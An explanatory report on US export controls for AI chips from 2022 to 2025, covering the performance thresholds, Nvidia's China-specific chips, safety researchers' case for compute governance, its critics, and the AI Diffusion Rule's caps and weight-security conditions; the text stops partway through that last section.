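# US Chip Export Controls as a Way to Govern AI, 2022 to 2025

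## What the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 controlled

US chip export controls require companies to get government permission before they send advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. The United States issued the first broad set in October 2022, aimed at China, and widened it in October 2023 and December 2024. The stated purpose was military, to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons design, intelligence work and surveillance. Over the same years, people who study the safety and governance of AI came to see the rules as the main working example of compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to influence how people build and use AI. A group of researchers made a detailed case for compute governance in February 2024. How much the rules could contribute to it depends on what they covered, which was less than the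 common phrase "chip ban" suggests. Each rule set numerical thresholds for chip specifications, and companies could freely ship a chip that fell just below them.

### Compute, chips and licences

"Compute" is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, using a huge body of text or other data. The A100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform at best about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and in practice a chip might sustain 40% of its peak. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, would take one A100 about 2,500 years and ten thousand of them about three months. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, therefore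 buy chips by the thousand. They also need fast links between the chips, because each chip does a share of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others, and a slow link leaves chips idle.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It publishes a list of controlled goods, each with a technical description and a set of destinations. Exporters must apply for a licence to send a product that fits a description to one of the destinations listed for it. BIS also publishes how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will nearly always refuse the licence, and a "presumption of approval" means it will nearly always grant it. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies, universities and institutes. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that others in the same country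 might receive without one.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so these controls would matter little if US law stopped at the border. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to chips made abroad. Under the version for AI chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a foreign-made chip falls under US licensing when three conditions are met. The chip must meet the performance tests. It must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. And the seller must know, or have reason to know, that the chip is going to China. The second condition excludes almost nothing, because the agency reasoned from supply-chain data in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that any integrated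 circuit can be presumed to involve at least one American tool. The reach of the chip rules therefore depends on the American position in chipmaking equipment and design software, and sending such a chip from Taiwan to China requires a US license.

### October 2022: two tests, both required

BIS justified the first rule, released on October 7, 2022, almost entirely in military terms. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens and China's announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. BIS treated AI as one of several uses for powerful chips.

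Some older American controls applied only when a person knew that an activity contributed to a prohibited military use. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, had made such uses hard to recognise. A test of the chip's performance avoids this problem because it applies to every buyer in China, but it also stops sales to buyers with no military connection.

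The rule controlled a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, meaning the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, counted in both directions and leaving out traffic with memory;
- a processing performance of 4,800 or more, meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

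The 4,800 threshold applies to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Popular summaries often leave out the bit length. A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on numbers that are half as long and less precise, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that difference. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a product of 4,992. The rule covered the A100 because this product was just over 4,800 and the chip's interconnect bandwidth was exactly at the other threshold, 600 GB/s.

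Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's full processing power, and so the same score of 4,992, but an interconnect bandwidth of only 400 GB/s. The rule covered only chips that met both its processing and interconnect conditions, so the A800 needed no licence under it. Nvidia made the same cut to the H100, its next and much faster chip, to produce the H800. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University described the China-specific chips as a lawful response in which Nvidia had designed around the interconnect limit.

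Export licences for finished chips would achieve little if China could make equivalents, so the 2022 rule also reached into chip factories. BIS put certain advanced manufacturing machines on the control list and then went further, requiring a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if the exporter knew it would help make advanced chips at a Chinese plant. Technical lines defined "advanced" here too:

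- for logic chips, which do the processing, a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or a non-planar transistor design;
- for NAND flash memory, 128 layers or more;
- for DRAM, the working memory of computers, a half-pitch (a measure of how finely the factory draws its circuits) of 18 nanometres or less.

American citizens and companies also needed a licence to ship or service wholly foreign equipment for such plants. Most applications faced a presumption of denial, but BIS promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. The rule also controlled parts for any Chinese supercomputer with more than 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet or less. It tightened the foreign direct product restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

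### October 2023: density, data centres and headquarters

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the chip tests. The agency had concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the interconnect test, so slower interconnects no longer kept chips such as the A800 and H800 outside the controls.

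What remained of the old tests was the measure of processing, now under the name total processing performance, or TPP. The regulation defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, the step D = A × B + C that makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. For the A100 it gives 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992, as before. The 2022 rule had used the bit length of the longest input or output. BIS changed this to the longest input to the multiplication after commenters pointed out that exporters could calculate the old figure in several ways. As in 2022, the formula uses the figures for dense matrices, not the doubled figures that brochures often quote for calculations in which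 the chip can skip zeros.

The rule added a second measure to TPP, called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon. The area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, which in practice means more modern manufacturing processes. BIS said the measure was meant to prevent buyers from purchasing many small chips that together match a forbidden large one. CSET added that officials probably wanted to lower the TPP line from 4,800 to 1,600, but a limit of 1,600 alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards. Performance density helps avoid this by distinguishing a modern, efficient chip from an old one with the same TPP.

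For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the result was a set of zones.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Full licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, with a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, with a 25-day review |
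| Anything lower | | None under these tests |

Chips not meant for data centres, mainly gaming chips, were not controlled if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800. Above that, exporters only had to give advance notice. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for which an exporter to China had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait. To decide whether a chip was meant for data centres, officials would look at its features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and at how the company advertised it.

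The first row of the table now covered the A800, whose TPP of 4,992 was enough by itself, and the H800. Nvidia's next design for China was the H20. Its reported speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 points short of 2,400. Its reported silicon area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a performance density of roughly 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rules begin to apply to chips in that TPP range. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice.

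The chip's large area made this possible. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres to stay under a density of 3.2, and a smaller, more economical chip with the same TPP would have exceeded that limit. The density test worked as BIS intended against small chips used in large numbers, but it did much less against a large chip running well below its potential. With the interconnect test gone, Nvidia also no longer had a regulatory reason to slow the links between chips.

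The 2022 rule had applied to China and Macau. The new rule changed the technical tests and, by CSET's count, added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that chips would pass through them to China. Exports to these countries now needed a licence, but applications carried a presumption of approval unless the destination was under a US arms embargo or the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China or Russia.

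The headquarters test was a new tool against circumvention. BIS had learned that some Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. CSET gives examples of how the rules would apply to an H100. An Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably be refused the chip, while a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud there would probably get it. Tencent's German subsidiary would need a licence even though the new country-based restrictions did not cover Germany, and officials would decide the case on its merits. The restriction applied to purchases, so a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips from a cloud provider abroad.

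BIS's stated reasons had also changed. In 2023 it wrote of chips that could "train frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications", and it listed uncrewed combat systems, target recognition and cyber attacks among those applications. It was also worried that large dual-use models could help in designing weapons of mass destruction. BIS was still concerned about a Chinese military with better tools, but it was now also trying to prevent the training of a certain kind of model. That brought its concerns close to those of AI safety researchers, who had their own reasons to care who trains such models.

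CSET notes that foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, cannot readily calculate TPP or density from a design file, so they rely on the customer's word about whether a chip exceeds the limits. BIS gave them a cruder signal. If the finished product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry had to investigate before going ahead.

### December 2024: memory and the machines that make chips

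The third round of rules, which BIS released on December 2, 2024, separately controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and package right beside the processor. BIS argued that much of a faster processor's speed is wasted unless memory capacity and bandwidth rise to match, and that HBM is critical "to both AI training and inference at scale". Inference means running a finished model.

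Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, limits how fast it can generate a reply. For a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, the chip has to read essentially all 70 gigabytes to produce each successive piece of text. If the memory delivers 3,500 GB/s, the chip can do that 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 50 pieces of text per second however fast the processor is. Operators can produce more text in total by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but the limit for each user remains. The tests in the 2022 and 2023 rules did not measure memory bandwidth.

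The new control covered memory with a bandwidth density above 2, measured as the bandwidth of the stack or package in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. A stack that delivers 400 GB/s from 100 square millimetres, for example, has a density of 4. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, and it chose a density measure so that nobody could avoid the control by using a larger number of smaller stacks. Buyers headquartered in China faced a presumption of denial. An exemption let American and allied companies send less advanced stacks, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants that such companies owned and operated, even in China, provided they tracked every unit.

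The control applies to HBM as a separate part. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, whether the product needs a licence depends only on the older tests of TPP and performance density. This reflects the control's aim of slowing China's own chip industry, whose AI chips, BIS wrote, relied on imported HBM. A Chinese firm could still buy an H20 with HBM inside, but to buy HBM for a processor of its own design it now needed a licence that it was unlikely to get.

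Most of the package concerned chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) described the package as a way to "further impair" Chinese production of advanced chips for weapons and AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), describes new controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software. The companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024).

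For a small group of these organisations, 16 by Morgan Lewis' count, BIS wrote a further foreign direct product rule. Under it, a foreign-made machine can require a US licence because it contains a single chip made with American tools. BIS added the rule because it had found that the Chinese plants it was worried about kept buying equipment from outside the United States. The rule largely exempts exports from a list of countries whose governments can control such equipment themselves, so restricting suppliers there depends on diplomacy.

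BIS also published warning signs, which suggest the kinds of evasion it had faced. One is a factory for older chips ordering equipment that only an advanced factory would need. Another is a physical connection between a building for older chips and a building where advanced production takes place. Exporters must treat two such buildings as one plant unless they can demonstrate otherwise.

### What sellers did with a fixed line

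In December 2024, BIS also rewrote its 2022 test for DRAM. The old test was based on half-pitch, which left a gap like the one that had allowed the A800. Factories could pack in much more memory by making each cell more compact or by stacking layers, without drawing finer circuits. The new test covers DRAM with either a memory cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

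The newer metrics for processors, HBM and DRAM thus all include an amount per unit of area. Such ratios are effective at stopping a seller from splitting one powerful part into several weak ones. But a seller can still spread moderate performance over a large area of silicon, as Nvidia did with the H20.

Export controls would still be hard to run without fixed thresholds. An exporter has to know before shipping whether a product needs a licence, and a vague standard would lead cautious firms to hold back goods that nobody meant to restrict. Even the 2022 rule, which set explicit numbers, drew the complaint that only a small group of specialists could follow it. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculation. However the rule is drafted, if exporters can use a published threshold to comply, chip designers can use it to design chips that the rule doesn't cover.

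The limits reduced the performance Chinese customers could buy, and the second set reduced it more than the first. The A800 had a third less interconnect bandwidth than the A100 but the same processing power. The H20 had less than half the A100's processing power, despite being a newer generation of chip. How much these losses hold back a developer depends on whether it needs the chips to train models, where processing power matters most, or to run them, where memory often matters most.

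Delays in updating the rules helped sellers. The gap that allowed A800 sales to China stayed open for a year, and CSET reported that the Biden administration thought AI was moving fast enough to call for new rules every year. Notice periods also help buyers. In 2023 BIS defended the sudden start of the original controls by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese firms stockpile. Companies had four weeks after publication to comply with the 2024 HBM control. The H20, which was under every limit BIS had set by then, stayed on sale in China into 2025.

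## How safety researchers made the case for controlling compute

American officials wrote the chip rules mainly to hold back a military rival. By then, a small group of researchers had spent several years studying the same hardware to find out whether anyone could steer the development of AI. Chips looked like the easiest part of that development to control.

### Early arguments about hardware

Hwang (2018) was one of the first to make this case at length, in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Most writing about AI and society at the time mentioned computing power only as a cause of recent progress. Hwang argued that hardware production is more centralised, easier to monitor and harder to hide than software or data, and he expected export controls to play a significant role in policy. He also doubted that this advantage would last, because methods that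 learn from fewer examples might reduce the need for chips, and anyone worried about their chip supply would have an extra reason to develop them.

In November 2018 the Commerce Department announced that it was considering export controls on AI itself. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe mostly opposed the idea in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019). Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which later became one of the main places for research on compute. The three authors argued that a control works only if the countries behind it dominate the supply and the good is hard to move undetected. Most of AI fails both tests; an algorithm, for example, fits on a thumb drive. They made one exception, for the equipment and expertise used to design and produce AI processors, where a few democracies still had an edge.

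In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET, a Georgetown research centre, argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could keep China dependent on imported chips by refusing to sell it the machines for making advanced ones. Their plan was quite different from a chip embargo because it assumed that China would go on buying most of its chips from democracies. In 2021 Lennart Heim's series of forum posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, brought the subject to readers concerned with AI safety and presented compute as a promising place to intervene.

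### Reactions to the October 2022 rule

When the first broad rule came out, many of these readers relied on *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations", but it was much less clear whether they were good for safety.

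A week after the US announced the controls, Stephen Clare discussed their possible effects on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, written as poppinfresh (2022), he said he could not tell whether the controls would slow Chinese AI by years or decades. He saw arguments that they could either raise or lower the risk of war. Cutting trade in chips leaves the two countries with less to lose from a later break, but it might also postpone a dangerous moment when one power overtakes the other. He also asked whether a hostile step on chips would make it harder to cooperate on pandemics and climate change.

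Aidan O'Gara was a little more favourable in *US restricts GPU sales to China*, posted the same month on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. He expected that slowing Chinese AI would look good to someone worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. But he worried that a China less reliant on American chips would also be less open to American influence later, when it might matter more. A long comment under the post was far gloomier. The commenter called embargoes "one-shot weapons", feared that a China cut off from Taiwan's chip factories would have less to lose by destroying them, and predicted that Chinese AI research would stagnate at the scale of 2022. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers later proved that last prediction wrong.

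Outright opposition came from the left. In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, of quietly pressing the White House towards a more aggressive policy. A Jacobin follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), traced the October 2022 rule to CSET, which had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Davis's evidence was that senior White House figures had come from CSET and had earlier written in favour of such controls. This shows a shared outlook and a way for ideas to reach the White House, but not that worry about the far future drove the decision. BIS justified the rule by citing weapons and surveillance.

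### The theory of February 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) turned these scattered arguments into a general theory. Several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such policies would regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung et al.), a summary of the paper, said that suspicion of bias was healthy and that no author necessarily agreed with everything in it.

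The theory starts from how much compute matters. The amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and models had reliably improved with it. Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make compute governable:

- Detectability. The chips for a frontier training run usually stand in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so outsiders can often find the building, though they cannot see what runs inside it.
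- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.
- Quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Concentrated supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines, which print the circuits, from a single Dutch company, ASML.

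They rate data, algorithms and human talent below compute on every one of these. They also argue that a government should act before a model exists, because a copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen chips, and a thief who steals the weights can run it in secret.

Control over compute could help governments in three ways. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for example through a registry of chips or reports from cloud companies. Enforcement means stopping or punishing people who break the rules, by cutting off their compute or, more speculatively, through limits built into the chips. Allocation means changing who has compute and how much. Export controls are mostly a form of allocation.

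Export controls are only a small part of what allocating compute could include. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" also proposes that a government could give cheap compute to medical research or cyber defence, so that protective technology arrives before dangerous technology. It could help poorer countries get chips ("positive redistribution") or make chips harder for chosen countries to get ("negative redistribution"). It could also try to set the pace of the whole field, for example through a quota on the number of AI chips made each year, or a reserve that buys most new chips and releases them gradually, somewhat as a central bank manages money. A quota would raise prices and discourage new factories, and a reserve would give great power to whoever ran it. Another option is a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle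 physics.

### Existing policies and the uranium comparison

Sastry and colleagues list four ways governments were already using compute: paying for domestic chip factories and computing centres, subsidising access for researchers outside the big companies, restricting exports, and requiring developers above set thresholds to report.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set the main American compute threshold. Companies had to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. No publicly known model had passed the higher threshold by February 2024. Renting that much compute was estimated to cost at least $100 million, but the assumptions behind the estimate imply several times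 more. H100 chips, each running at 30% of a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, would need about 94 million chip-hours, which would cost about $520 million at $5.60 an hour.

The threshold lasted only until January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Ball (2025) pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many such thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimated in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that it would cover three or four models that existed at the time.

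The 2024 paper is guarded about export controls. It cites existing policies "not to suggest that what is being done is wise or effective", but to show that compute governance was already happening. It explains that controls on a whole country hinder harmless research, give Chinese firms a reason to make their own chips, reduce the revenue of companies in democracies, and may make researchers from the target country feel personally targeted. The paper therefore calls for research into narrower methods. Heim and colleagues describe one, a chip that can exchange data quickly with only a small number of others, so that a buyer could use it for ordinary work but could not combine thousands for a frontier training run. No such chip existed, though BIS had asked the public for ideas of this kind in its 2023 rule.

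The researchers used the control of nuclear material as their model. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into a concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or, with more work, into material for bombs. Similarly, chip factories turn raw materials into processors, which developers use to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. In both cases the critical step is slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Chips may be easier to control, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single manufacturer, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

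The researchers who compared chip controls to nuclear controls acknowledge that the comparison fails in places. Chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. More seriously, a published bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium, but published model weights let others use a model without the expensive step of training it. The nuclear system also has international inspectors and offers states help with civilian nuclear power if they give up weapons. The chip rules of 2022 to 2024 offered China nothing comparable.

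The paper's five guardrails are a useful test for the chip rules:

1. Leave out small-scale computing and chips that have nothing to do with AI.
2. Protect privacy.
3. Use compute controls only for harms too grave to leave to penalties afterwards.
4. Review the thresholds at least once a year.
5. Add legal safeguards such as public comment, independent inspection and review by courts.

The rules do fairly well on the first, since they focus on data-centre AI chips, which by the paper's estimate made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. They do worse on the last two. The A800 stayed on sale for a year before BIS restricted it, and the 2022 rule took effect before the public could comment.

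### Four aims and one instrument

Supporters of the controls have had at least four aims, though they often speak as if they all wanted the same thing. A control directed at China serves some of those aims much better than others.

Export controls are best suited to keeping an American lead, because they limit the main rival's access to compute without restricting domestic developers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the decision to sell Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China would help Chinese firms make up for a shortage of compute in training frontier models, at least in the short term. If so, Chinese firms were short of compute, which supports this view of the controls. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be careful, and the chip rules impose no safety requirements on American developers.

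The same control does almost nothing to slow AI in general. Demand for AI chips was so high in early 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders, so a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in China goes to another customer. The control affects where AI advances more than how fast it advances overall. Slowing AI everywhere would require something like the quota or the reserve.

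Restricting compute can curb misuse by Chinese military and surveillance agencies by limiting what they can build and run, but it does nothing about a criminal in another country who downloads a published model. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one processor and $200. Restricting compute also won't reliably stop a large state from building a single dangerous system. According to Ball, even leading supporters tend to agree that the controls will not keep China from training frontier models, and hope instead to deny it the economy-wide benefits of running AI at scale. The early rules were poorly designed for that goal. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticises them for targeting training while the H20, a capable chip for running models, stayed on sale.

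The fourth aim is leverage, which means using access to chips to obtain an agreement or a safety standard. It works only if China still wants American chips and Washington is willing to sell them on some condition. Sastry and colleagues mention failure to regulate AI as one possible ground for withholding compute. Under the rules of 2022 to 2024, a Chinese laboratory could not earn a licence by passing a safety test or accepting an audit, so the controls gave it no reason to do either. An administration could still have offered to relax the controls in a negotiation, but each year of denial gave China more reason to find other suppliers.

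### Racing and cooperation

Leung and colleagues warned in 2019 that a contest over AI could split the world into rival technology blocs, and that some cooperation with China on safety research and standards might be necessary. More recent critics add that the idea of a race is partly a way for technology companies to win support for policies they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how these companies used fear of China to promote an agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

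Defenders answer that the rivalry existed before the controls, that a competitor with fewer chips is less able to race, and that a longer lead gives the leader time to test its systems. Competition among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weakens the last point, because a wide American lead over China does not slow the race between those companies.

The United States and China still had some contact over AI after the controls began. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, two weeks after BIS had widened the rules, and a year later their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither commitment was binding, so this is weak evidence that deeper cooperation remained possible. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such cooperation might need reliable information about each side's compute. In the Cold War, inflated estimates of Soviet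 missiles led the United States to build more of its own. Reliable information about compute might prevent a similar mistake, although in some cases it could make a race worse. An export ban doesn't provide this information and, if anything, gives Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips they have.

### Chinese self-sufficiency

Ball thinks the controls worked "reasonably well" but may still backfire. They appear to have made China redouble its investment in chips, and he regards a separate Chinese supply as inevitable, after which the United States would have nothing left to withhold. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, which increased the worry that the controls were speeding up China's development of its own supply. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Sastry and colleagues cite, thought it might have been wiser to keep China reliant on democratic suppliers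 for longer.

Allen replies that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. That is true, but it doesn't show how much faster the work went afterwards. The ban on finished chips also gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, but the controls on manufacturing equipment make it harder to supply them. Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan avoided creating this captive market by using equipment controls without the wider ban on chips.

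Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon the most dangerous AI systems will arrive. People who expect them within a few years can accept that China will make its own advanced chips in fifteen years, while those who expect a longer transition will think export controls use up an advantage too early.

Cold War history gives the critics some support. The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that such a system grows over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, and that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The chip controls also grew, but around a much narrower product with far fewer makers, which is the property the case for compute governance most depends on.

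### Better algorithms

Every year developers find ways to reach the same result with less compute, and chips get cheaper too. Ball estimates that the cost of any capability falls to about a tenth within roughly 12 months. A chip limit that keeps a capability out of reach today may therefore fail to do so next year.

The standard reply, which Sastry and colleagues take from work by Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes absolute from relative capability. Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and a new method makes each unit ten times as productive. They now have the equivalent of 1,000 and 100. The weaker developer can do what only the stronger could do before, but the stronger can also do more than before and still has ten times as much compute. It can also run more experiments, so it has a better chance of finding the next improvement.

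This argument assumes that more compute keeps producing better models and that new methods help large and small developers about equally. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument supports only some of the aims of the controls. A national lead depends on relative position, such as a ratio of ten to one, but the risk of misuse depends on the absolute level of capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. At Ball's rate, a tenfold disadvantage in spending delays a developer by about a year. Sastry and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest that controls on compute may affect when and to whom a capability spreads more than whether it spreads, and that governments should use the delay to build defences.

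Some dangerous systems may not need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A compute limit low enough to cover such models would also cover a lot of harmless research.

### Concentration of power

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, object that control over compute gives too much power to those who hold it. Large companies could shape the rules to hurt smaller rivals, and a government could use them against its critics. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the danger, calling compute governance "a double-edged sword", and propose keeping its scope small. By their estimate, only about one chip in 400,000 made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so controls limited to those chips would hardly affect ordinary computing.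 This works only as long as frontier AI needs special chips. If developers learned to train large models on many linked gaming cards, a government would have to choose between a weaker control and a much more intrusive one.

Export controls also concentrate power in some countries at the expense of others. Safeguards such as public comment and court review help less here, because they mainly protect people and companies inside the country that makes the rule. A foreign university has little say in whether the US government lets it buy chips. The paper adds that a government might reasonably prefer to send chips to countries that can prevent theft and misuse, but those countries tend to be rich, so such a policy would deny compute mostly to poorer ones.

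## The AI Diffusion Rule, DeepSeek and the reversal of 2025

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration extended the chip rules to the whole world. BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, soon known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The Trump administration withdrew it on May 13, so no company had to obey its caps. Its design still matters because it came closer than any earlier American rule to what researchers had meant by compute governance.

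### Who could buy how many chips

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send top-tier data-centre chips anywhere, even to an ally. These were the chips for which the 2023 rule had already set a presumption of denial for China. Exceptions to the requirement divided countries into three groups.

Eighteen allies were nearly exempt: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of them could import as many chips as it liked after signing a certificate and promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them out to train outsiders' most advanced models. Little changed for the arms-embargoed countries, and BIS would still refuse nearly every application to export chips to them.

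All other countries, from India to Poland to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fell into a middle group. BIS would normally approve licenses for chip exports to each of these countries up to a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the cap was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. Each faster chip used up more of the cap. The cap did not depend on a country's size, so India had the same allowance as Luxembourg. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as much.

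Small orders did not count toward the cap. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty buyers in one country could import more in a year than the cap allowed that country in three years.

Companies with larger plans could apply to become validated end users, which BIS clears in advance. The rule created two kinds for data centres:

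- Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and one approval let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least 50% at home.
- National status was open to companies from any country not under embargo, but each approval covered a single country. A company from the middle group could get it only if its government had reached an arrangement with Washington.

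Chips that went to these companies did not count against the country cap, and the ceilings for national status rose steeply.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
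| National status, per company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| National status, per company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

By 2027, one cleared company in the UAE could own about six times as many chips as all the uncleared buyers there combined could import under the basic cap.

### Security conditions and model weights

Companies had to meet a long list of conditions to get clearance. Each data centre needed an outside audit every year against the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services. It could have no windows in the server area, and it needed either roving guards at all hours or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response. Companies had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from their supply chains, vet their staff, and report twice a year how many chips they held at each site. They also had to keep the chips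 from being used for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would check that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

Some conditions protected the models themselves. The company had to keep weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a few defined functions. A connection carrying only about 63 kilobytes per second could transfer a terabyte of weights in that time.

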